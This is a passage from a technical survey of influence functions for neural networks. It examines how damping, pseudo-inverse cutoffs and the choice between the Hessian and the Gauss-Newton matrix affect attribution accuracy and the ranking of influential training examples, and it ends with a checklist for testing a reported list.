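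The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume that r stays bounded and that training settles at a local minimum, which rules out runaway growth. Schioppa and colleagues don't assume this, so their bound also covers stretches of training where the loss curves downward. Which result describes a given network depends on how long those stretches last. For real networks, the fading that Schioppa and colleagues measured is the more direct evidence.

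### Leaving out the flat directions

The geometric approach still inverts the Hessian, but only along some directions. *TLXML* (Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to score the influence of whole training tasks in meta-learning, where a model trains on many small tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. The paper ignores where training ends up along the flat directions and defines influence as the part of the response perpendicular to them, −H⁺∇L.

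To test this, they trained small networks on 128 tasks, then used each training task as the query. A good method should rank that same task first. The table shows the task's average rank, where 0 is first place, as they kept fewer of the largest eigenvalues of the exact Hessian. The MiniImagenet network's Hessian had 1,285 eigenvalues, 92 of them negative, and the Omniglot network's had 1,413, 428 of them negative.

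| Eigenvalues kept | MiniImagenet | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.6 | 66.0 |
| All except the negative ones | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| 512 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| 32 | 0.0 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

Random ordering would give an average of roughly 66, so the full inverse did about as well as chance on Omniglot. This is unusually clear evidence that negative eigenvalues can ruin scores, but it is weaker evidence for the pseudo-inverse in particular. A task can never appear harmful to itself under any matrix without negative eigenvalues, and that includes the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. Recognizing a duplicate is also easier than predicting the results of retraining, and discarding small eigenvalues made those predictions worse in the LDS tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST described earlier.

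Another experiment by Mitsuka and colleagues fits the idea that influence is local. They used the scores to predict how the trained parameters would change if the 2,048 lowest-scoring of 8,192 training tasks had less weight, then moved the parameters in that direction. At four times the step that corresponds to deleting those tasks, test accuracy rose from 0.663 to 0.674. Retraining without the tasks gave 0.667, which was not a significant gain.

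Computing all the eigenvalues is infeasible for large models. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, compute a few with Arnoldi iteration, which for a symmetric matrix is the Lanczos procedure described earlier. They run about 200 steps to approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H, then keep the eigenvalues largest in absolute value and invert only those. This reduces each gradient to a short list of numbers, which made scoring 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than with LiSSA. They applied the method to models with up to 300 million parameters.

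Selecting by absolute value keeps large negative eigenvalues, which still enter with the wrong sign. For one image classifier, negative eigenvalues made up 7 percent of the total magnitude of the top 100. The damage is limited because an eigenvalue of −5 gets a weight of only −0.2. Truncation removes the negative eigenvalues near zero, which would otherwise get enormous weights.

They give two reasons for discarding the rest. First, if the curvature estimate is equally noisy in all directions, the variance of the inverse along a direction of curvature h grows as 1/h², so small eigenvalues contribute mostly noise, which is a sound reason for caution. Second, they show that truncation changes the quadratic approximation to the loss by at most ½|h|‖d‖², where h is the largest discarded eigenvalue and d is the change in parameters. This bound gives limited reassurance, because a gradient component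 b along a direction of curvature h moves the parameters by b/h. The bound for that move is b²/(2|h|), which increases as h shrinks.

Their experiments can't settle the matter, because they mostly tested whether high scores identified mislabeled or corrupted examples. On a large image classifier, Arnoldi only slightly outperformed a random projection that ignores curvature, and Schioppa and colleagues say that curvature may be unnecessary for that benchmark.

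### Whether the new settings are more natural than λ

The number of eigenvalues to keep in Arnoldi iteration is the hardest parameter to choose on principle. In image classifiers, the number of eigenvalues much larger than the rest is about the number of classes, but keeping only those would discard nearly everything that distinguishes two examples of the same class. In practice, people choose the number based on available memory and compute.

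A pseudo-inverse has one natural cutoff, at zero. Dropping directions with exactly zero curvature requires no judgment, and dropping negative ones is easy to defend. But this keeps the tiny positive eigenvalues, which get huge weights, and the Omniglot results show that they can do harm. The spectrum has no gap, so any cutoff above zero is a choice. Mitsuka and colleagues tune the cutoff without retraining, by trying several numbers of eigenvalues (from 64 to 8,192 in their larger networks) and keeping the one that best ranks each task first for itself.

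Of the two settings in Bayesian influence, β and γ, only β has a natural value. It is 1 in ordinary Bayesian statistics, which would make nβ 47,500 in the ResNet-9 experiment, but the experiment used 200. The paper defends such departures by arguing that the effective size of the dataset under iterative training need not equal n, and it acknowledges that nobody has a rigorous way to choose β or γ. γ has no counterpart in ordinary statistics, where the prior is not centered on the trained parameters.

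On CIFAR-10, the LDS was stable for nβ from 100 to 3,000 and γ from 1,000 to 100,000, provided that the sampler had converged once its first 100 draws were discarded. The implied λ varies by a factor of 3,000 over these ranges. One explanation is that λ was already above most of the curvature, where damped scores change slowly with λ. On the language model, the results were sensitive to the settings.

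Chain length is a hidden setting, much like early stopping in an iterative solver. In the Pythia speed comparison, chains started at the trained parameters and ran for 500 steps. With the plain form of the algorithm, the variance along a flat direction would have reached only about half its final value by then.

Training time is the best-justified way to set the amount of regularization, because it is a fact about the run. It can be calculated by summing the learning rates, and the recursion then determines how much weight each direction should get. The calculation is less clean in practice, because the Hessian changes during training, so early and late steps count differently, and optimizers such as Adam give each parameter its own rate. Users of the damped inverse can also set λ from the summed learning rate, because damping is linked to early stopping. Differentiating through training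 adds a different treatment of negative curvature.

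## Does the curvature that Gauss-Newton discards matter?

Most damped scores in current use contain no negative curvature because they use the Gauss-Newton matrix G and omit the residual curvature R. Researchers disagree about how much that omission matters. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* calls G a natural surrogate for the Hessian because it leaves out the indefinite term, which causes trouble in inversion. Hong and colleagues argue that R can also contain useful curvature information. They trace the preference for G to optimization research, where numerical stability is a priority and G supplies the more important curvature along the training path. An influence score relies on a single inversion, so it has no later step in which to correct an error, as an optimizer does.

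### When there is little to discard

R is small relative to G in a very wide network with a suitable initialization and a small learning rate. Under squared loss, it is also small in a network that fits every training example almost perfectly. Reaching a minimum doesn't guarantee such a fit, because the average gradient can be zero while individual errors remain.

In a ReLU network, R has nonzero entries only between layers, and K-FAC and EK-FAC ignore those entries. They would therefore approximate the same blocks whether they started from H or G. Many language models instead use smooth activation functions, such as GELU in GPT-2, and their R also has nonzero entries within layers.

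### A minimum where R changes the answer

R can affect the score even at an exact minimum. Take the earlier network with output w₁w₂ and a single target of 1, and train it with weight decay δ = 0.5. One minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 0.71, where the output is 0.5 and the output error is −0.5. The output's gradient points along (1, 1), and the curvature in that direction is

1 (from G) − 0.5 (from R) + 0.5 (from weight decay) = 1

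If the example gets weight 1 + ε, retraining moves the output to 1 − 0.5/(1 + ε), which rises at a rate of 0.5 at ε = 0. The exact Hessian also gives a score of 0.5. Leaving out R raises the curvature to 1.5 and lowers the score to 0.33. Leaving out the weight decay as well restores the correct score, because R and the weight decay cancel here. The best constant to add to G can therefore depend on R, which G omits.

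Geertsema and Geertsema found a much larger discrepancy in small trained networks. Their comparison isolates R unusually well because both matrices were positive definite and included the same weight decay term. They also solved the Gauss-Newton system to a relative error of 0.0001. They measured fit by the coefficient of determination, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predicting the average every time. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, it was 0.93 to 0.96 for the response of predictions to changed training targets, but −0.49 to −0.19 for influence, which is worse than a constant prediction.

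This is good evidence that discarding R can harm influence estimates even when H has no negative eigenvalues. It is weaker evidence about rankings, because the coefficient penalizes errors of scale that a rank correlation ignores. The networks were also very small, with 769 or 3,841 parameters.

### Five matrices on handwritten digits

Hong and colleagues measured the effect on the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, without weight decay. They used tanh activations, which give R entries within layers as well as between them. They then computed influence scores from five matrices, each a cruder approximation than the one before:

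1. The exact Hessian H.
2. The Gauss-Newton matrix G.
3. G without the interactions between layers.
4. EK-FAC.
5. K-FAC.

For the LDS, they trained 50 networks on each of 100 random halves of the training data, for a total of 5,000 retrainings per setting. They also measured each matrix's curvature error by multiplying training gradients by the approximate inverse and then by H, and recording how far the results were from the original gradients.

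Matrices with smaller curvature errors generally gave a higher LDS. Hong and colleagues divided the total change from H to K-FAC among the four steps. The table shows how much of that change came from replacing H with G.

| Layers | Units per layer | Training epochs | Share of curvature error | Share of LDS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 10 | 3.5% | 72% |
| 8 | 16 | 100 | 2.6% | 19% |
| 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 0.04% | 5% |
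| 4 | 16 | 100 | 0.2% | 40% |
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 1 | 128 | 100 | 9.2% | 14% |

The 72 percent must be a share of the total LDS loss, because the four figures add up to 100 in every setting, although the paper's text describes it as a drop in percentage points. A share alone does not show how far the LDS fell. If K-FAC's LDS was 0.10 below that of H after 10 epochs, discarding R accounted for about 0.07 of that gap. By 1,000 epochs the five matrices gave more similar results, so the total loss was smaller, and discarding R accounted for only 5 percent of it.

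The abstract also attributes most of the lost accuracy to K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues. The tables support this for curvature error in most settings, but not for LDS, where the inaccurate eigenvalues account for at most 46 percent of the drop.

Curvature error is a poor guide to LDS partly because it is much larger when curvature is underestimated than when it is overestimated by the same factor. Suppose an approximation has the right eigenvector but gives it curvature g instead of the true value h. The error along that eigenvector is (h/g − 1)², which is 81 if g is ten times too small and 0.81 if g is ten times too large. A few directions with underestimated curvature can therefore dominate the total, whether or not they matter to the query.

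The decline over training in the eight-layer network agrees with the theory, since output errors shrink as the network learns. Hong and colleagues found that the size of R relative to H fell sharply and then leveled off, as one would expect if R and G eventually shrink together. The four-layer network is harder to explain. Discarding R was still the step that caused the largest loss after 100 epochs, so the problem is not confined to the first few epochs. Widening the single-layer networks also did not reduce the share of the loss that came from discarding R, perhaps because 128 units is still far from the very wide regime.

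The most striking figure is also among the least certain, because it comes from a deep network early in training. Hong and colleagues say considerable uncertainty remained in early-epoch and deep settings even after 5,000 retrainings. They used one small dataset and no convolutional networks or transformers.

### What the cutoff could explain

Hong and colleagues avoided damping because they thought it would bias the matrices differently and make the comparison unfair. Instead, they used a pseudo-inverse that drops eigenvalues with absolute value at most 0.0001. This keeps negative eigenvalues below −0.0001, which enter the score with the wrong sign, so it is surprising that the Hessian did best.

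R may have helped because it contains information about how the network responds to retraining. But it may also have helped by moving eigenvalues away from zero, which limits their weights much as damping does. Suppose a direction has curvature 0.0002 in G and 0.01 in H. The weight it receives depends on how one treats small eigenvalues:

| Treatment | Weight with H | Weight with G |
|---|---|---|
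| Cutoff at 0.0001 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Cutoff at 0.001 | 100 | 0 |
| Damping, λ = 0.01 | 50 | 98 |

With the cutoff Hong and colleagues used, G gives this direction 50 times as much weight as H does. If a few such directions dominated the scores after 10 epochs, moderate damping might have fixed G without restoring R. Hong and colleagues did not vary the cutoff or try damping instead, and they acknowledge they do not know how sensitive their results are to either choice. Their experiment shows that H worked better than G under one treatment of small eigenvalues, but not whether R itself was the reason.

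The table also suggests that R can be ignored when all its eigenvalues are much smaller in magnitude than λ, because H + λI and G + λI then have nearly the same inverse. R matters when λ is comparable to the magnitude of those eigenvalues or smaller, so it matters most to people who damp lightly. For a network like the ResNet in which Schioppa and colleagues found an eigenvalue of about −5, even λ = 1 would count as light damping.

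### Solving the damped system more accurately

Another line of work keeps G and inverts it more accurately. ASTRA, the EK-FAC-accelerated solver by Wang and colleagues, converges to the inverse of the full damped matrix G + λI, so it corrects EK-FAC's approximation errors but still omits R.

The experiments compared ASTRA with EK-FAC on two tabular regression datasets, several image classifiers and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 1,000 to 10,000 retrained models per setting. At the same λ, ASTRA had a higher LDS in almost every setting. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many of them, and averaging influence scores over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. On Fashion-MNIST, ASTRA's advantage became much larger after averaging, which suggests that randomness in training had hidden much of the benefit of a better inverse.

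These results are strong evidence that EK-FAC's errors lower the LDS. They do not show that λ was well chosen, because each comparison held it fixed. Wang and colleagues set λ from the learning rate and the number of training steps, using the link between damping and early stopping, which is a reasonable way to avoid tuning. The values ranged from 0.0009 for one of the tabular datasets to 0.10 for a version of Fashion-MNIST with 30 percent random labels and only three epochs of training.

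Solver accuracy cannot determine which λ to use either. In the earlier example with two training points, the exact solution has no solver error, yet it ranks B first at λ = 0.001 and A first at λ = 0.1. A better solver may also change which λ is best, because some of the damping that helps EK-FAC may only compensate for EK-FAC's own errors.

Fast convergence does not show that λ is well chosen either. By Klochkov and Liu's rule for LiSSA, Mistral 7B would need about 24 steps at λ = 500 and 224,000 at λ = 0.05. They chose λ = 5 "for sake of demonstration" and concluded that LiSSA is feasible for large models if the damping is large enough.

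That choice is extreme for Mistral. They estimate the mean eigenvalue of its Gauss-Newton matrix at about 0.00008, so λ = 5 is roughly 60,000 times the mean. Each eigenvalue h adds at most h/λ to the effective dimension, so the total is at most about 115,000 in a model with 7 billion parameters. Convergence at this λ is no evidence that the solver could handle the flat directions where R is most likely to matter.

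Klochkov and Liu also checked LiSSA against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the penalized retraining problem that Bae and colleagues introduced. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet. The two methods agreed for some training images, both gave values close to zero for others, and both gave large values that did not match for a third group.

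They suggest that in the third group, fine-tuning moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation to hold. That is hard to reconcile with the extra weight they gave each image, which was only ε = 10⁻⁸. At λ = 5, the predicted parameter change is at most two billionths of the gradient's length. Numerical instability in one of the calculations seems at least as likely an explanation. Even perfect agreement with the PBRF would not have tested R or λ.

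Poor convergence can also make a matrix look worse than it is. On ResNet-18, Klochkov and Liu compared LiSSA with batches of 100 images, the size their theory recommends, and batches of 10. LiSSA converged more slowly with the smaller batches, even when ten runs were averaged to use the same total amount of data. A comparison of H and G that relies on LiSSA would therefore need to show that both calculations converged. This is harder for H, because Klochkov and Liu's condition for choosing the batch size applies only to G.

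### What language models can show

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of handling curvature in their GPT-2-type models. GradSim compares compressed gradients without correcting for curvature. TrackStar uses an empirical Fisher built from the compressed gradients of training and query sentences. K-FAC approximates G. All three methods omit R, so the comparison is evidence about whether G is better than cruder substitutes.

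For each query, they paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one and ranked training sentences by the difference between their two scores. They again measured the share of relevant sentences in the top ten. In the largest model, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, and GradSim was consistently the weakest.

Results also varied widely with the kind of query. The best method reached 86 percent for "there are" with a quantifier, but only 30 percent for reflexive pronouns. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the language model, reached 100 percent for reflexives, so a method can do well on this measure just by matching words. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

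They found no clear gain from EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction. The scores from K-FAC and EK-FAC had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. EK-FAC's average precision over the four constructions was only 0.2 percentage points higher than K-FAC's at λ = 0.1, and 0.4 points higher at λ = 0.01. They therefore used plain K-FAC in their main experiments, which saves a pass over the training data.

In the digit networks, by contrast, moving from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 18 to 46 percent of the LDS loss. The two studies differ in model size, data and damping, but the simplest explanation is that counting relevant sentences is too coarse a test to detect such errors. If so, it would probably miss the effect of R too.

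An experiment by Klochkov and Liu suggests why finding related text may not require R. They took ten sentences about history and science, paired each with a paraphrase, and measured similarity with the gradients of OPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. Multiplying the gradients by the damped inverse of G made unrelated sentences look less alike, so the paraphrases stood out better. They compare this to search engines giving less weight to common words. In their interpretation, the inverse suppresses the steep directions, which may represent general features such as sentence structure.

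At λ = 5, the inverse mainly reduces the weight of directions with large eigenvalues and weights flatter directions nearly equally. Meterez and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues of H and G agreed closely in the language model they measured. If that holds for OPT, restoring R would change these similarities very little. It could still change predictions of retraining outcomes, for which flat directions appear to matter more.

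### Separating R from the treatment of small eigenvalues

A decisive experiment would give H and G an equal chance to benefit from damping. One could take small networks like those of Hong and colleagues and compute scores from

G + tR + λI

where t runs from 0 (the Gauss-Newton matrix) to 1 (the full Hessian). For each t, one would choose the best λ on half of the retrained subsets and measure the LDS on the other half. Hong and colleagues themselves propose testing λ from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1 and cutoffs from 10⁻⁸ to 0.01. One set of 5,000 retrained models would be enough for every combination of t and λ in a given setting.

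If H still had the higher LDS when each matrix used its best λ, R would contain information that damping cannot replace. If G matched H, its earlier deficit would have come from the treatment of small eigenvalues. Testing H with its negative eigenvalues removed would show whether any benefit came from directions where R adds positive curvature. The test should include ReLU networks and noisy labels, since the activation function determines where R has entries and label noise keeps the output errors large.

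For GPT-2, one could replace G with H in an iterative solver and reuse an existing set of retrained models. But the solver would converge only if λ exceeded the magnitude of H's most negative eigenvalue, and damping that heavy could hide much of the difference between G and H.

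## How far does damping alone change which examples rank highest?

Changing λ can change the size of influence scores, how well they predict retraining, and the order in which they rank the training examples. Comparing predicted and actual changes in the query output shows the effect on size. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how accurate the scores are regardless of their size. Measuring the effect on order requires no retraining, only scores from the same model at two values of λ. Most published sweeps over λ report the LDS or a similar accuracy measure, so they show how λ affects accuracy but leave its effect on order largely unknown.

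Influence scores can overstate or understate the effect of removing data. With λ at 10⁻⁸, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that their scores for diffusion models usually overstated it, while Koh and colleagues had found the opposite for groups of examples in logistic regression. The small λ could explain the overstatement, since a larger λ would usually shrink the predictions, but so could the choice of curvature matrix. Sindlinger and colleagues avoid the question of size by rescaling every transformed gradient to unit length, so their scores lie between −1 and 1 whatever the value of λ.

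### What a change in LDS implies about order

If the LDS changes on a fixed set of retrained models, the scores must have changed by more than a common shift and a common positive factor, but the order of the examples may be the same. Suppose four examples score 4, 3, 2 and 0 at one value of λ and 6, 3, 2 and 0 at another. Their order is unchanged, but the total for the first and fourth rises from 4 to 6, while the total for the second and third stays at 5. The pair with the higher total is now different, which can change the LDS.

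LDS can also change a lot when the scores change little. Over random subsets of a fixed size, the correlation between two sets of predictions equals the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores that produced them. If the Pearson version of the LDS rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the correlation between the lists can be anything from −0.92 to 0.98.

Two sets of scores can have a correlation of 0.98 and still share none of their top ten examples. For instance, if 5,000 examples have normally distributed scores and the top ten swap scores with ten examples whose scores are near zero, the Pearson correlation between the old and new scores is about 0.98 and the Spearman correlation is about 0.99.

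### Sweeps scored by retraining

Wang and colleagues, who also proposed the rule for choosing λ without retraining, ran the broadest sweeps. They used a fully connected network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. In each experiment they varied one or two settings, held the rest at default values and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models. With 50 models, the correlation for a single query has a standard error of roughly 0.14. Comparisons between λ values are more precise than that because they average over queries and use the same models at every λ.

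In one sweep, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of scores computed with conjugate gradient, but reweighting the directions may not be the only cause. The larger λ may also have reduced solver error, because the solver ran for ten steps by default with no check for convergence, and convergence is usually slower with a smaller λ. It may also have made the matrix positive definite, because the score used the Hessian itself, which may still have negative eigenvalues after damping of 0.0001.

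Wang and colleagues also found that as λ grows, the LDS often rises to a single peak and then falls. Two values of λ on opposite sides of the peak can therefore give the same LDS but different rankings of the examples.

The same caution applies when accuracy hardly changes with damping. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and compared predicted group effects with retraining. The Spearman correlation stayed nearly constant on both datasets for two of the four methods. It was less stable for the other two, and for one of them it clearly fell at larger λ on MNIST. The stable results suggest that the choice of λ within this range matters little when those two methods are used to predict group effects, but they are weaker evidence that the same individual examples stayed at the top of the ranking.

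### Why larger projections make λ matter more

Wang and colleagues found that the LDS of TRAK and LoGra became more sensitive to λ as the dimension of the random projection increased. At a dimension of 8,192, TRAK did poorly at low λ, but with a well-chosen λ it had a better LDS than at smaller dimensions. This sensitivity, together with TRAK's default λ of zero, explains why increasing the dimension had lowered the LDS in the original work on TRAK.

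The earlier example with two training points shows why sensitivity grows. The curvatures are 1 and 0.01, the query is (1, 0.1), and the training examples are A = (1, 0) and B = (0.2, 0.5). Suppose the projection keeps only the sum of the two components. The query becomes 1.1, A becomes 1, B becomes 0.7 and the curvature becomes 1.01, so the scores are

A: 1.1/(1.01 + λ)

B: 0.77/(1.01 + λ)

After the projection to one number, damping divides both scores by the same amount, so A ranks first at every λ. Without the projection, B ranks first when λ is below 0.056, which makes the projected order wrong in that range.

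The theorems of Hu and colleagues on projection size generalize this example. Without damping, a projection to fewer dimensions than the rank of the curvature matrix must send some direction with nonzero curvature to zero. A gradient along that direction then gets a projected score of zero with itself, although its true score is not zero, and rescaling the scores cannot correct this.

With damping, the required size depends on the effective dimension instead of the rank, because losing a direction matters less when damping has already suppressed it.

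Together, the two results suggest why TRAK seemed to get worse with a larger projection. A larger projection brings the score closer to the unprojected one, but at λ = 0 poorly estimated flat directions can dominate the unprojected score, so matching it more closely can make TRAK worse.

Hu and colleagues bound the error in each score, which guarantees the right order only if the error is small compared with the gap between two scores. Their bound is ε times the square root of the product of the two gradients' undamped scores with themselves. In the two-direction example, this is 1.4ε for A and 7.1ε for B. At λ = 0.1 the true scores are 0.91 and 0.64, so the bound guarantees the right order only if ε is below about 0.03. The required projection size grows as 1/ε², so the projection must be about ten times as large as for ε = 0.1. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

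### Exactly flat and nearly flat directions

Exactly flat directions of the empirical Fisher drop out of the unprojected score, as explained earlier. Nearly flat ones do not, and λ determines how much they contribute. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, the training gradients have a root-mean-square component of √h. For each unit of query gradient, the direction therefore typically contributes

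√h / (h + λ)

At λ = 0, the contribution equals 1/√h, which grows without limit as h approaches zero, although it is zero when h is exactly zero. For any positive λ, the contribution is largest at h = λ and shrinks as h moves away from λ in either direction. At λ = 0.01, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 5, while a direction with curvature 1 or 0.0001 contributes about 1. Lowering λ to 0.0001 moves the peak to a curvature of 0.0001.

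Changing λ therefore shifts the score's emphasis from one band of directions to another. An example's rank may hardly change if its gradient has the same relation to the query in both bands, but the top of the list can change a lot if the bands capture different features of the data.

### Diffusion models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested a range of λ values on diffusion models with 38 million parameters, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-2 or all 50,000 from CIFAR-10. TRAK and its variant D-TRAK often failed when λ was too small, while EK-FAC worked reasonably well at any sufficiently small value.

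The ranking probably changed little in the EK-FAC result. Once λ is far below every eigenvalue h that matters to the score, the weight 1/(h + λ) is close to 1/h, and lowering λ further barely changes the scores or their order. In practice, TRAK had no range of λ over which its scores were this stable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe the low rank of its empirical Fisher as a potential problem, which their K-FAC approximation of the same matrix avoids.

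They measured changes in order for gradient compression rather than damping, by calculating the Pearson and rank correlations between scores from compressed and uncompressed query gradients. Storing each number in 8 bits left the order of the training images almost unchanged, but a low-rank compression that Grosse and colleagues had used for language models did not. Calculating the same correlations between scores at two values of λ would directly show how much damping changes the order.

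They also removed the 2 or 10 percent of training images that each method ranked highest for a generated image, retrained, and measured how much the loss on that image rose. Influence functions with K-FAC consistently picked more influential images than the other methods. This test is better evidence about top-ranked examples than an LDS, but they used it to compare methods and used the LDS for the damping sweeps.

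### A network with eight training examples

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied λ on a network small enough to analyze by hand. It has two linear layers with 50 hidden units and learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. At checkpoints during training, they computed the dog's influence on the loss for the other seven. They used both the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix, with λ from 0.001 to 10 times the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue.

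Lee and colleagues' main result is that influence changes sign during training. A dog example helps the network learn about a sparrow while it is learning to separate animals from plants, but hurts later, when it is learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog shows the same pattern, and they report that the damped scores show it too.

Damping can reverse a sign too, even when the checkpoint stays the same. To see this, suppose the two layers have learned each distinction equally strongly, as small initial weights roughly ensure. Let vₖ(i) be example i's coordinate on distinction k, gₖ the strength with which the network has learned that distinction, and rₖ the remaining error. If the loss is a sum over examples, the damped Gauss-Newton score of example z for the loss on example q is

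I(z, q) = −Σₖ Σₗ [(gₖ + gₗ)/(gₖ + gₗ + λ)] vₖ(z) vₖ(q) rₗ² vₗ(z) vₗ(q)

If the 15 outputs correspond to the 15 groups in the hierarchy, from all living things down to each single item, the full strengths are 3.87 for what all eight items share, 2.65 for animals versus plants, 1.73 for mammals versus birds and 1 for dog versus cat. At a point early in training when the first two strengths are 3 and 0.15 and the others are still about zero, the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix is 6. The table shows the dog's scores at that point. A positive score means that more weight on the dog raises the other item's loss.

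| λ ÷ largest eigenvalue | Cat | Sparrow | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.067 | +0.178 | +0.002 |
| 0.01 | −0.091 | +0.121 | +0.014 |
| 0.1 | −0.109 | +0.021 | +0.049 |
| 1 | −0.047 | −0.002 | +0.027 |
| 10 | −0.0070 | −0.0007 | +0.0039 |

The sparrow has the largest score in magnitude under the lightest damping and the smallest under the heaviest, and its score changes sign in between. The formula is symmetric, so the same scores apply when the cat, the sparrow and the pine are training examples and the query is about the dog. The sparrow is the most harmful of the three at the two lowest values of λ, and the pine is the most harmful at the other three.

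The reversal happens because the network represents all the animals almost identically at this point, so correcting its output for the dog's mammal features also pushes its output for the sparrow toward those features. Light damping permits a large correction of this kind, while heavy damping permits only a small step, in which the features that the dog and the sparrow share slightly outweigh those that separate them.

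Only the heavily damped scores have the same sign that Lee and colleagues found at this stage by retraining. Similarly, in their search over settings for Bayesian influence, strong localization, which acts much like damping, agreed best with retraining. Both results concern a network that is still learning, so they do not imply that heavy damping is better at the end of training.

Much of the tested range of λ is also too small to remove the full Hessian's negative curvature. At the same moment, the full Hessian's most negative eigenvalue is about −2.5, nearly half the size of its largest. Any λ below about 2.5 therefore leaves the damped Hessian indefinite, and the scores can also change sign near the poles.

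### Direct comparisons between rankings

Few studies compare one model's rankings at two values of λ. The most direct statement comes from K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*. They trained small image classifiers to distinguish zeros from ones and the letter A from B, with at most 1,000 training images. Using the exact inverse Hessian, they observed that small changes in damping changed the influence scores "a lot". They give no figures, and the scores can change without changing the ranking.

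Their other measurements offer indirect evidence. They trained each classifier from four random initializations and compared the rankings for 200 test images. The last column shows the percentage of the top tenth of training images that two rankings shared. Two random rankings would share 10 percent on average.

| Dataset | Score | Spearman correlation | Shared top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Influence function | 0.01 | 26% |
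| Digits | Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 59% |
| Letters | Influence function | 0.00 | 27% |
| Letters | Gradient dot product | 0.91 | 63% |

As λ becomes very large, the ranking by influence scores approaches the ranking by dot product. If the two methods had ranked the images nearly alike within each network, their rankings would have been about equally stable across networks, but they were not. The order must therefore change substantially somewhere between the λ that K and Søgaard used and very heavy damping. This does not show how much a tenfold change in λ would matter.

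For language models, the closest evidence is the high rank correlation between joint and factored damping described earlier. Switching between the two left most of the order intact. When Sindlinger and colleagues changed λ itself, they measured only the percentage of relevant sentences in the top ten. This percentage changed most for "there are" with a quantifier under factored damping, from 82.9 to 86.5 percent.

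The order can change considerably even when relevance changes this little. When Sindlinger and colleagues approximated the query gradients by low-rank matrices, the scores for sentences with the right construction had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the other schemes. Yet on the same 16 queries per construction, the percentage of relevant sentences in the top ten was at most 6 points below the best scheme's. This percentage stays the same when one relevant sentence replaces another.

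### A rough estimate, and some rankings that should hold

In the absence of direct measurements, a simple model shows how much change to expect. Suppose the eigenvalues fall in proportion to 1/rank, close to what Meterez and colleagues measured for part of a language model's Gauss-Newton spectrum. Suppose also that the gradient components are independent, with variance equal to the curvature, and that the query resembles the training data. If the spectrum extends far above and below both values of λ, and one is c times the other, the correlation between their scores is

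√c · ln c / (c − 1)

For scores that follow a bell curve, this correlation also determines how much the top 1 percent of examples should overlap:

| Ratio of the two λ values | Correlation between scores | Shared top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.47 | 11% |

By this estimate, doubling λ changes the ranking little, but a tenfold change replaces most of the top 1 percent. With a steeper spectrum, falling as 1/rank², the correlation for a tenfold change rises only to 0.85. The estimate is least reliable for the top of the list, because real influence scores often have a few extreme values, and near-copies of the query may stay at the top across a wide range of λ.

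Damping has a limited effect on rankings by self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, an example with more than ten times another's self-influence still ranks higher after a tenfold change in λ in either direction. This is because a tenfold increase in λ multiplies each direction's contribution by a number between 0.1 and 1. The contributions to self-influence never have opposite signs, so, like any score with this property, it shrinks by at most a factor of ten.

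For other scores, contributions of opposite sign can cancel at one λ and not at another, so a large lead makes a change in rank less likely but does not rule it out. The four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data had at least 30 times the influence of the next patient, so moderate damping would probably have left them at the top. Damping could more easily reorder a list whose tenth and hundredth scores differ by 20 percent.

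### Checking a reported list

Anyone with the trained model and the scoring code can test how far a list of influential examples depends on λ. Only the last step of the test requires retraining.

1. **Find out how strong the damping was.** Record λ for each layer, whether the curvature is a sum or an average over examples, and the mean and largest eigenvalues. For an iterative solver, also record the step size and the number of steps, since early stopping adds hidden damping.

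2. **Recompute the scores at a tenth of λ and at ten times λ.** Keep the model, the candidate examples, the curvature data and any random projection the same. With EK-FAC, only the final division changes. An iterative solver must converge at each value, or the comparison will mix damping with solver error. The plain gradient dot product is a cheap addition that shows the limit of heavy damping.

3. **Compare the rankings for each query.** Heo and colleagues did this for compressed and uncompressed EK-FAC scores, with 1,000 candidates and 100 queries for the language model OLMo 2. They calculated the Spearman correlation over all candidates and a measure called NDCG@20, which checks how many of the original top 20 remain there and gives more credit for the highest positions. With the usual logarithmic weights, losing an example from first place costs 14 percent of the maximum, while losing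 one from twentieth place costs 3 percent. *Make Every Example Count* (2023), which examines self-influence in noisy language datasets, uses the overlap between the top tenths, on the ground that users normally care only about the highest scores. Report the worst queries as well as the average.

4. **Check the signs.** Heo and colleagues compared signed scores. Taking absolute values would hide a case like the sparrow's, in which an example changes from harmful to helpful.

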